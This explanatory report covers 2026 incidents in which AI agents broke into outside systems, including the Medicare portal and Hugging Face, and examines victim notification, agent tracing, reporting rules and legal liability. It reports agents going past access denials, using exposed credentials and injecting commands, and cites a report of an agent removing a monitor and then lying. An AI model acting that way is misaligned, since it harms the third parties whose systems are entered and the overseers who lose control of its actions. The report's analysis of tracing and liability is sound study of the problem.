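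Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare portal at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Canberra time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) gives Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's date of 18 June, which was still the date in California. The portal had denied the agent access, but the agent "didn't accept no for an answer", Albanese told reporters (Jose and Thomas, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, 2026).

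The agent ran commands on the server, wrote files to it, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records, and the defence minister said that the portal held none. The theft still poses a risk to Services Australia, since stolen credentials can open other systems, but Albanese said that the evidence so far showed no wider compromise of the network.

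OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address meant for security tips from the public. The email offered a briefing and supporting evidence but described the matter as a "security vulnerability". Nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours. Staff then spent several days checking whether the vulnerability was real, and confirmed it on 15 September. According to Information Age, the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

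The email was also wrong about credentials. It told Services Australia that OpenAI had found no evidence of the model accessing them, but the company's public statement 18 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The error mattered because a victim that believes its credentials are safe has less reason to replace them. The email was inaccurate even after four weeks of delay, which makes it harder to excuse the delay as time spent checking facts.

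OpenAI's review found activity at three other Australian agencies.

- At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model used the public crime map to obtain configuration details, operational logs and website metadata.
- At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system.
- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents downloaded statistics that appear to have been public, and failed in separate attempts to get past access controls.

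TechSpot describes the activity at the other agencies as involving public information, which is fair for the institute but too generous for the other two. OpenAI says it is unclear whether the Victorian data should have been accessible. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that the company notified the four agencies between 10 and 24 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions a later notice about a sixth government site, but Bot Mutiny is a small specialist site and the report has no official confirmation.

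OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the access and the response. The company's chief strategy officer apologised again to a parliamentary committee on 6 October.

### How long the victims waited

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took weeks to find the intrusion and then weeks to report it. The other two cases were faster at one or both of these stages.

| Case | First intrusion | Developer found it | Developer told the victim | Days from intrusion to discovery | Days from discovery to notice |
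|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Up to 55 | At least 29 |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 20 July | 8 | 1 |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April (earliest) | 24 July | 27 July | 85 to 114 for the earliest | 3 |

Anthropic reported within three days, including a weekend, which shows that a developer can report quickly once it knows. But it was still trying to reach the third organisation on 30 July, and it took at least six months to find the fourth incident, which dated from January.

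Hugging Face needed the notice least, because it had already detected the attack, shut the agents out and published a disclosure on 16 July. It had also reported the incident to law enforcement, according to The National (2026). But it did not know who the attacker was. OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face that day, apparently to ask whether OpenAI itself was affected. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found in OpenAI's internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because an attacker had used them, according to an OpenAI conference talk recounted in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI realised only then that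 the attacker was its own model. The one-day figure in the table is therefore partly due to luck.

Anthropic began its search because of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review prompted by the same attack. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed the attack, the victims found in those searches might still not know. There is a record of whether the victim noticed the intrusion itself for four organisations in the table, and only Hugging Face did. These four aren't a fair sample of victims, since a developer searching its own logs will find many intrusions that nobody else saw. But the result does mean that detection by victims cannot be the main safeguard, particularly for small organisations.

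### More than 100 notices

OpenAI posts updates on its review on a page titled *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. On 25 September, the company said it had notified dozens of third parties. In an update on 30 September, it said it had notified more than 100 as of 26 September and expected to send more notices.

OpenAI notifies an organisation if a model bypassed the organisation's security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of its services. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* adds a third ground, misaligned behaviour that harmed a website or service in some other way. The cases so far fall into five groups: bypassing access controls, using exposed credentials, injecting commands or database queries, accessing the internal workings of a running service, and "agent spam",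 meaning posts on other people's sites that somebody may have to clean up.

These criteria are fairly broad. They cover the chemistry wiki as well as Hugging Face, and Zahn reports that OpenAI sends a notice when it cannot tell whether data was meant to be public. OpenAI set the criteria itself and also decides which cases meet them.

OpenAI estimates that a person would need 66 million years to read the 50 petabytes of records as plain text. The company is working back through them month by month. It starts with a broad search, AI reviewers then make three passes, and human investigators examine what remains. The work uses about 7,000 of Nvidia's most powerful processors and costs more than half a million dollars a day, which few other operators could afford. A security firm that ran an agent on the wrong network would have much less to search, but it might also have kept far fewer records.

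OpenAI generally does not name the organisations it has notified, and leaves them to decide whether to go public. This spares them embarrassment and the attention of other attackers, but their customers and users must then rely on them to pass on the warning. If an agent had copied the delivery company's customer list, OpenAI would tell the delivery company, and the customers would find out only if the company chose to tell them or had a legal duty to.

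### Why a victim cannot trace an agent

A victim's records show where a connection came from and which account it used, but these don't identify the operator. If the furniture retailer's agent logged in to the delivery company's server with the password it had found, the delivery company would see a correct password and the address of a rented machine. The company might assume an employee was working from home and never investigate. Part of the attack on Hugging Face came from a container belonging to a Modal customer, so the address led to another victim.

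Chocron and colleagues describe the problem as evidence split between two parties. The victim sees what the agent did but not the model behind it. The vendor hosting the model sees every request and the account that sent it, but not what the agent then did to outsiders. An investigator can combine the evidence by hand, with legal orders where necessary, but this is slow.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes agent identifiers, which show people and services that they are dealing with an AI agent. An identifier may also include which system the agent runs on and who is responsible for it. In the simplest version, the operator registers the agent, and the agent's software attaches the identifier to each request. The server that receives the request logs the identifier. If something goes wrong, the server's owner looks up the identifier and calls the listed contact.

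With such a label, Services Australia could have traced the June activity to OpenAI, but only once it looked, and it did not notice the breach until OpenAI's email arrived. An operator can make labels harder for its agents to avoid by attaching them at the gateway through which all its agents' traffic leaves. However, an agent that takes over somebody else's machine outside the gateway can still send unlabelled requests from there. Websites could encourage honest operators to use labels by turning unlabelled agents away, but a hostile operator can leave the label off, or copy somebody else's if it has no digital signature.

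Chan and colleagues also propose activity logs, in which the operator or another party records some of an agent's inputs and outputs. Logs help after an incident and don't require the agent's cooperation. The Medicare breach is known only because of OpenAI's logs. But the evidence had been in those logs since June, and it didn't help the victim until somebody searched them. A victim usually has no right to search an operator's logs, and a hostile operator may keep none. Even an honest operator may delete them to save money or protect its users' privacy.

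### Tracing an agent through what it reads

In the method that Chocron and colleagues published in 2026, somebody plants a distinctive piece of content, which they call a canary, where an agent will read it. Whatever an agent reads usually has to pass through the model, so the canary also appears in the vendor's log, next to the account that paid for the request. The method works without a label or the operator's consent.

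1. The victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body secretly picks several canaries from a large set and puts them where the agent is likely to find them.
3. It notes when the agent reads them.
4. It sends the canaries to the vendor, together with a narrow window of time.
5. The vendor searches that part of its log for sessions containing enough of the canaries, and returns the matching accounts for investigation.

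The use of several canaries keeps innocent customers out of the result. If the window contains $M$ unrelated sessions, and each canary turns up in any one of them by chance with probability $p$, then the expected number of sessions that contain all $k$ canaries by accident is

$$M p^k,$$

provided that the canaries appear independently of each other. With a million sessions and fairly ordinary canaries that each occur in one session in a hundred, a single canary would produce 10,000 false matches, but four together would produce 0.01. (These numbers are only an illustration.) A truly unusual string, such as an invented parcel number, may be enough on its own.

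Unusual strings work only if the operator isn't trying to remove them. A hostile operator can put a filter between the agent and the model to rewrite everything the agent reads. Chocron and colleagues counter this with canaries defined by meaning rather than exact wording, such as a particular combination of subject, page type, layout and style. The agent needs this information to do its job, so removing it also makes the agent worse at the attack.

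They tested the method on agents that handled communications, browsed the web and carried out hacking exercises. Canaries made of exact strings gave near-perfect detection when the operator did not try to evade them, and canaries based on meaning still worked after rewriting. They also found that a vendor could search logs at the scale of a large commercial service. The results are encouraging, but they come from the method's inventors and assume that the vendor is honest and still has the relevant log.

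A hostile operator can avoid the method by running a downloaded model on its own machines, where no vendor sees the requests. Chocron and colleagues place this case outside their scope. A vendor can still cut off an operator that uses a stolen account, but tracing the requests leads to the account's owner. The victim also cannot tell from the attack which company hosts the model, so it may have to ask several vendors.

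The method also needs an agent that is still active. Services Australia learned of the agent nearly three months too late to plant anything. A victim might instead send the vendor something the agent had already read, such as an unusual file name. This would work only if the vendor had kept its logs for long enough and the victim could say roughly when the agent was active. It would suit cases where an honest developer's agent had strayed, because the developer has good reason to help and may hold the whole transcript.

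### Who has a legal duty to report?

Five sets of rules could apply to a developer or a victim, depending on where they operate. One is the EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the other four concern AI.

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | How fast | Must the third party be told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | The organisation that controls the personal data | Data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | The people whose data it is, if the risk to them is high |
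| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | No |
| EU code of practice | Providers that have signed it | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | No |
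| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | A state office | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | No |

Of these rules, only the GDPR requires anyone to tell the people harmed, but it places the duty on the organisation that held their data, which in these cases is usually the victim of the break-in. If the delivery company is in France and the agent copies its customers' addresses, the company must report the breach to the French data protection authority unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and must tell the customers if the risk is high. The 72-hour deadline for reporting to the authority starts only when the company becomes aware of the breach. If the company hasn't noticed it, Articles 33 and 34 do not clearly oblige the agent's developer to tell the company. A company that processes data on another's behalf must warn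 the other of a breach without undue delay, but a developer whose agent breaks in uninvited is not processing data on its victim's behalf.

The AI laws put the duty on the developer, which is more likely to know. But its reports go to a public authority, and most of the events that trigger them are much worse than a break-in. Article 55 covers "serious incidents", such as deaths, serious damage to property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers infringements of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, which might include a large leak of personal data. The code of practice sets reporting deadlines of two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The attack on Hugging Face looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, though it is again unclear whether Article 55 applies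 to a model that never reached the market.

California's threshold is higher still. A "critical safety incident" there generally involves death, bodily injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The term also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. That could arguably include some of the agents in ExploitGym, but the Medicare breach would probably not qualify. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. California exempts these reports from public-records requests, so a victim could not request them to check whether it appears in one. New York's amended act is closely modelled on California's but has a shorter deadline.

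If all these deadlines had applied to the Medicare breach, counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report to New York by 15 August, the AI Office by 17 August and California by 27 August. Services Australia could still have been waiting for its email in September. An authority that received a report might pass it on, but none of the four AI instruments gives the victim a right to hear from the developer.

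The rules on AI developers also do not cover many operators, including evaluators such as AISI and small firms that run someone else's model. None of these rules specifically requires developers to search old records for victims they do not know about, though such searches uncovered most of the 2026 cases.

### Promises and proposals

Most victims instead have a developer's promise. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, commits the company to disclosing examples of concerning behaviour, but it is voluntary and covers reports to the public rather than notices to victims. In October, the company told Singapore that it would alert affected organisations as soon as it was confident that an incident had occurred. It did not commit to a deadline, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. Chris Lehane,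 OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that some governments want a thorough analysis first, while others want to know at once. He thought governments should set their own deadlines within a common standard.

The disagreement seems easier to resolve than Lehane suggests, because a developer can send a short warning first and the analysis later. The GDPR already allows organisations to report a breach to the authority in stages. In the first message, the developer needs to say only that an agent may have entered a certain system on a certain day, what it may have taken, and whom to call. OpenAI could have sent Services Australia that much by mid-August and corrected the point about credentials when it learned more. Some early warnings would be false alarms and take up recipients' staff time, but checking a false alarm usually does less harm than leaving a stolen password in use for another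 month.

In the United States, three federal bodies published ten voluntary practices for handling "control incidents" on 16 October. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*, their definition covers agents that take significant uninstructed actions and compromise controls set by the operator, so it describes the event from the operator's side. A Senate bill, S. 5601, would give the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers 72 hours to report incidents that pose an acute risk to national security. It had not become law by late October, and it would not help a third party such as a teacher with a wiki. Australia may go further. Its government is working with OpenAI on formal reporting protocols and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

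## When is an agent's intrusion a crime?

A person who deliberately broke into the Medicare portal or Hugging Face's servers would have committed a crime. The US offence requires a person who meant to enter the computers, and such a person is very hard to find in OpenAI's own announcement of the Hugging Face attack. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* nevertheless says that every element of the offence seems to be present in the announcement.

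The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. For its most general offence, prosecutors must prove that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond what they were authorised to access, and obtained information as a result. The Act covers "protected computers", which in practice means almost any machine connected to the internet.

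### Authorisation after Van Buren

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, was allowed to search a licence plate database for work. He ran a search in exchange for money, and prosecutors charged him under the CFAA. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits, such as restricted files, but not by looking at permitted information for a bad reason. The Court compared this test to asking whether a gate is up or down. It did not decide whether a written policy can put part of a computer off limits or only a technical barrier can.

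The delivery company's system was closed to the agent throughout the furniture retailer's test, even though the password in the shop's files would open it. The Medicare portal was also closed to the agent, because it had denied the agent access. Anyone may read Vanderbilt's news page, however, and a federal appeals court held in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* that collecting public data is not access without authorisation. An agent can therefore burden a public site with tens of thousands of requests without committing this offence.

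*Van Buren* also leaves the retailer's customers with little protection. If the tester is allowed to enter the customer database, reading the records out of curiosity is probably not a crime under the CFAA, unless the agreement put those records off limits and a court accepts that a written limit is enough.

### Who accesses the computer when an agent does?

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled on this question in *Amazon v. Perplexity* on 4 August 2026. Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an AI assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in the store, and it sued after Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic so that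 Amazon could block it. A district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of the store, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the order.

The appeals court decided that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and "whoever" means a person or a company. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the opinion as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court held that the user had accessed the site, because the user directed the assistant and the user's browser exchanged data with Amazon. The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make criminals of ordinary people who shop with an AI browser.

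Amazon objected that Perplexity's servers were directing the assistant. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* reports that Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser's autofill, while Amazon attributed its actions to the company that told it how to navigate. According to Stockopedia, one of the judges, Eric Tung, had suggested at the hearing that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter. The court's decision depended heavily on the product's design, and the judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

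MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's request to reconsider its ruling. Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). On 1 December a district judge narrowed the new complaint but let the claims about iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). If Perplexity's servers turn out to contact Amazon directly, the Ninth Circuit's ruling will lose its main factual basis.

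The agents that attacked Hugging Face had neither of the features that protected Perplexity. No user with an account had sent them to the site, and they were running on a task that OpenAI had set, not in a customer's browser. If such an agent is a tool, OpenAI is the obvious candidate for the person using it, since "whoever" includes companies. Ropes & Gray think a court may rule differently on a system that contacts a third party's servers without a user in between. The Perplexity ruling may therefore even help a prosecutor attribute the access to a developer, but the prosecutor would still have to prove that the developer intended it.

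### Why intent is the difficulty

Agents at Hugging Face wrote that the company was outside their authorisation. A similar entry in a human defendant's diary would be strong evidence of guilt. But an agent that is not a person cannot commit the offence, and its knowledge is not automatically attributed to its developer. A company normally acquires criminal intent through its employees, and an AI agent is not one. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that an agent's intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies" (carried in the Los Angeles Times as *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*). An article on Mondaq suggests that what an agent understood may help investigators judge whether the harm was foreseeable, but does not determine anyone's legal intent.

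An intrusion can be a crime even if no human picked the victim. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next, including many at universities and military sites that he had not individually selected. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended to access computers without authorisation, but not that he intended the damage. Schneier asks how OpenAI's case differs from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. The difference is that Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI says it meant its agents to attack only the targets in the test.

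Some lawyers think recklessness could fill the gap. The CFAA has three offences concerned with damage, and only one of them mentions it.

| Provision of section 1030 | What the person must do | State of mind about the result |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation or beyond it, and obtain information | None specified |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly send a program, code or command that causes damage | Intends the damage |
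| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and cause damage | Reckless about the damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and cause damage and loss | None specified |

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company could be liable under (a)(5)(B) if it disables safeguards and runs a capable model on a connected network. But recklessness in this provision applies only to the damage, and the defendant must still have accessed the computer intentionally. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that someone who deliberately runs a hacking agent thereby intends to enter every machine the agent enters.

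Transferred intent would not help the prosecutor. Under that doctrine, a person who shoots at one victim and kills another is still guilty of murder, because the shooter meant to commit a crime against somebody. An evaluator who aims an agent at a practice server has permission to attack it, so there is no unlawful intent to transfer. Congress also raised the standard for access from "knowingly" to "intentionally" in 1986 to exclude careless and accidental intrusions.

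Cohen and colleagues cite the Morris case and *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a court allowed a claim over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a car. Both cases show that a defendant can be liable for unintended damage. In both, however, the defendant meant to reach the victim's machine, and neither case involved a program that its operator expected to stay inside a test.

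Even if a court accepted the recklessness theory, (a)(5)(B) would leave out many victims, because the CFAA defines damage as impairment of the integrity or availability of data or systems. Deleting an account, as Opus 4.7 did, would count as damage, but merely copying a private file probably would not.

### Four possible defendants

The simplest case is a user who orders an attack. Prosecutors would have to prove that the user told the agent to enter a system, knew they had no permission, and obtained information from the system. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) treats the agent as the user's instrument, and the Perplexity ruling suggests the same. The conduct of GTG-1002's operators would easily fit the offence, but prosecutors would still need to identify them and bring them to court. Anthropic would not become their accomplice simply because Claude did most of the work. Just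 Security notes that accomplice liability requires conscious, culpable participation, and that knowledge alone is not enough.

The retailer's tester meant to enter the web shop and had permission. To convict the tester for the intrusion into the delivery company, prosecutors would need evidence that the tester wanted the agent to go there, or at least knew it was doing so and let it continue. If the agent asked whether to use the password and the tester approved, the approval would probably be enough. If the tester was asleep, prosecutors would have much less evidence of intent or knowledge. An instruction to reach the database by any means available falls in between, and Alston & Bird expect courts to ask whether the intrusion was a foreseeable result of such a vague order.

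Prosecutors might also allege wilful blindness, which courts can treat as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court said that the defendant must have believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it, and that recklessness is not enough. A tester who merely neglected to read the logs was therefore probably not wilfully blind, but one who switched off logging to avoid learning where the agent went may have been.

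Whether a developer that ignored warnings committed a crime depends almost entirely on what the warnings contained. OpenAI had two before the breach of Hugging Face: the agents' internet access in May and the security alert in June. Prosecutors would have to show that particular people knew that agents were entering outsiders' systems, or were practically certain to do so, and let the run continue. An alert about suspicious activity during a hacking test falls well short of showing that. As Alston & Bird point out, ignored warnings and disabled safety controls could still affect the analysis, because a jury can infer intent from what people knew. But a developer could be very reckless without being guilty of any offence in the table.

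Former prosecutors disagree about how far existing law reaches. Michael Zweiback, who once led the cybercrime section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, told the Associated Press that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. Raj called it a "pretty big stretch" to say that the companies intended the intrusions.

A developer that had no warning was not even reckless, because recklessness means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway. Anthropic believed that Irregular's exercises were offline, which would make it at most careless. Fewer developers can say they had no warning since July 2026, because everyone in the field now knows that test environments leak. But knowing this in general is not the same as knowing that one's own environment has an open connection.

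### What US officials have said about prosecution

Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026 before the incidents became public, directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage computers illegally. The order creates no new offence, so prosecutors must still prove intent.

FBI director Kash Patel took a narrower view before Congress in September, saying the bureau should pursue people who created rogue models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act", but not punish people who lawfully created something that a criminal later changed. Neither case covers what happened at Hugging Face, where the developer had a lawful purpose and no criminal took over the model. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the department would investigate if "anyone associated with AI violates criminal law", which commits it to very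 little. When the Associated Press reported these remarks in late September, the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation of the incidents.

### Could an operator claim to be doing security research?

Under a Justice Department charging policy in effect since May 2022, federal prosecutors should decline CFAA cases over good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and must work in a way designed to avoid harm to the public. They must also use their findings mainly to improve the security of that class of device or service, or of its users.

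This would help someone who sends an agent to look for flaws in a website, keeps it under control and reports the results to the owner. It fits the 2026 incidents poorly. OpenAI was studying its own models, not the security of Hugging Face. A prosecutor could also argue that an evaluation run without cyber classifiers or close monitoring was not designed to avoid harm, though an evaluator that had carefully verified its isolation would have a reasonable counterargument.

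An operator that never intended the access hardly needs this part of the policy, because its lack of intent is already a better defence. It gets more help from another part, under which prosecutors should charge access without authorisation only if the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. But the whole policy is guidance that a later Attorney General can change. It gives a defendant no enforceable right, and it does not bind state prosecutors, foreign governments or victims who sue.

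### British and Australian law

AISI ran its exercise in Britain, and the Medicare portal is in Australia. Both countries require more than recklessness for the intrusion itself.

| Law | Basic access offence | Where recklessness is enough |
|---|---|---|
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intentional access without authorisation | Damage, after intentional unauthorised access |
| UK Computer Misuse Act 1990 | Intent to secure access, knowing that it is unauthorised | Impairing a computer or its data, if the person knows the act is unauthorised |
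| Australian Criminal Code | Intent to cause access to restricted data, knowing that it is unauthorised | Impairing data by changing it, if the person knows the change is unauthorised |

The British Act states that the intent need not be aimed at any particular computer, so somebody who tells an agent to break into whatever it can find cannot avoid liability by saying that the agent chose the victim. But the retailer's tester would have a defence, because the tester neither intended nor knew about any unauthorised access. The Act also makes it an offence to create a significant risk of serious harm, for example to human welfare or national security, through an unauthorised act. Recklessness about the harm is enough, but the defendant must still know that the act was unauthorised.

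Australian law makes it easier to connect a developer with what its agent did. A person causes unauthorised access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, which avoids much of the argument about tools and users in the Perplexity case. Prosecutors can also attribute intention or knowledge to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. The law can apply to conduct abroad if the result occurs in Australia, so running the agent from California would not by itself protect OpenAI from prosecution. Prosecutors would still need to show that the company had at least tacitly permitted this kind of intrusion. A habit of rewarding models in training for getting round obstacles would be unusual evidence of that.

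### Should reckless operation be an offence of its own?

A new offence could cover anyone whose agent enters a computer system without permission, if they ran it knowing there was a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it would. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the operator wanted the intrusion.

The case for such a law is that intent becomes a less useful test as agents choose more of their own targets. The delivery company suffers the same break-in whether a person ordered it or an agent chose to do it, but at present it is clearly a crime only if a person ordered it. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers' position to owning a tiger and leaving its cage unlocked. Criminal law already punishes people for taking serious risks with cars and explosives. Such a law would also cover small operators, including people who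 run downloaded models, who fall outside the reporting rules for large developers. The Indian Express reports that Hugging Face's chief executive has no plans to sue OpenAI but fears the spread of attacks by agents whose creators are not accountable.

The most serious objection is that prosecutions could stop developers from looking for victims. Anthropic and OpenAI searched old records and notified victims, but a lawyer whose client faced criminal charges might advise against doing so. Careful testing could also count against a developer, because a result like AISI's, in which Astra attacked simulated outsiders, is the sort of evidence that would prove the developer knew of a risk. An operator that had never tested its agent could more easily say that it knew nothing. Cohen and colleagues recommend recording the risk assessment behind every decision to relax a safeguard. Such a record helps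 the developer if the precautions were good, but prosecutors could use it as a written admission if they were not.

"Substantial risk" is also hard to define, because any agent with a browser and a command line might be able to break into something, and a capable agent always carries some risk of overreach. If juries decided what the term meant only after an incident, evaluators might abandon the tests that reveal dangerous models. Deliberate attackers, who probably do more harm, would be little affected, because what they do is already a crime.

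A narrower offence would avoid much of this. It could apply only to operators that knowingly ran a hacking-capable agent without basic precautions, such as checking that a supposedly sealed environment was sealed, and whose agent then caused damage or took private data. Legislators could also bar the use of prompt notices to victims as evidence against the operator, so that warning victims would not worsen its legal position. Under such a law, Anthropic's mistaken belief about Irregular's environment would probably not have been criminal in July 2026. A developer that read about the mistake and repeated it a year later, without testing the connection, would find it much harder to defend itself.

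## Who pays for the harm?

A conviction would not repay the delivery company for the week its staff spent checking servers. To recover that cost, it would have to bring a civil claim. It would need to show only that its case is more likely true than not, and for some claims it would not have to prove that anyone intended the intrusion. But no existing claim fits these cases well, and courts have hardly begun to apply them to AI agents. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic itself warns that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

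### Negligence

The Indian Express reports that lawyers expect most civil claims over AI intrusions to rest on negligence. The delivery company would have to prove that the tester owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss of a kind that courts compensate. Lack of care looks fairly easy to show, because the tester could have limited the agent's connection to the web shop. The tester might reply that nobody could have foreseen an AI agent picking up a stranger's password and using it. That argument was plausible in early 2026, but every incident a developer publishes makes it less so.

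Evidence is a harder problem. A US court can order the tester and the developer to hand over their records during a suit, but the delivery company first has to know whom to sue. If notice comes late, the records may be gone. Operators at least have little legal reason to delay repairs. Under both California and federal evidence rules, a victim generally cannot use a defendant's later safety improvements to prove earlier negligence, so OpenAI's changes to its test environments since July are not an admission of negligence.

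### Comparing the cost of care with the risk

American judges have a rough formula for reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand wrote that skipping a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L,$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it, and $L$ the size of the loss.

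Suppose an evaluator plans 10,000 runs of a hacking exercise. Checking the isolation properly costs $20,000, and an intrusion costs its victim $500,000. Both costs are invented, and for simplicity the check removes the whole risk. Anthropic's July review found three incidents in 141,006 runs. At that rate, the expected loss in dollars is

$$\frac{3}{141{,}006} \times 10{,}000 \times 500{,}000 \approx 106{,}000.$$

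Before July, an evaluator might reasonably have thought the risk much smaller.

| What the evaluator knows | Incidents per run | Expected loss over 10,000 runs | Is it negligent to skip the $20,000 check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No developer has reported such an incident | 1 in 1,000,000 (invented) | $5,000 | No |
| Anthropic has reported three | 1 in 47,000 (observed) | About $106,000 | Yes |

The actual risk may be the same in both rows, but the disclosure changes what reasonable evaluators at every company in the field should know about it. The cost of the precaution also matters. If testing whether the machine could reach an outside address would have cost a hypothetical $1,000, skipping that test would have been negligent even before anyone reported an incident.

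The July rate is an unreliable basis for any of this because it mixes sealed runs with open ones. Juries rarely do the arithmetic anyway, since judges usually ask them only what a reasonably careful person would have done.

### Why purely financial loss is hard to recover

Suppose the delivery company proves that the tester was careless, but the agent only copied files and broke nothing. The company has lost staff time, paid an investigator and had some orders cancelled. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. In American and English law, a negligence claim usually does not cover it.

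*Spartan Steel v Martin*, an English case from 1973, shows how fine the distinction between physical damage and purely financial loss can be. A contractor's workmen carelessly cut a power cable, and a steelworks lost its electricity for more than 14 hours. The Court of Appeal awarded £368 for metal spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It refused £1,767 for four further batches that the works could have melted if the power had stayed on. In 2019, California's Supreme Court similarly held that local businesses could not recover purely financial losses in negligence after a long gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles suburb and the businesses lost their customers.

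Judges worry that one careless act could make someone liable to an unlimited number of people. An outage at the delivery company costs every shop that ships with it money, and then costs those shops' suppliers too. This is a sensible reason to reject the suppliers' claims, but a weak reason to reject a claim from the company whose server the agent entered. That company has a better case if the agent deleted or corrupted files, though American courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

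Laws against hacking cover clean-up costs. Under the CFAA, a victim can sue for the cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring its systems, if its losses reach $5,000 within a year. California's computer crime statute lets an owner recover the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything. But these claims require intentional or knowing conduct, which is very hard to establish when an AI agent has strayed from its task, and the CFAA expressly rules out suits over the negligent design of software. The victim of a careless test may therefore be unable to recover its clean-up costs, because the hacking laws require more than carelessness and a negligence claim may not cover that kind of loss.

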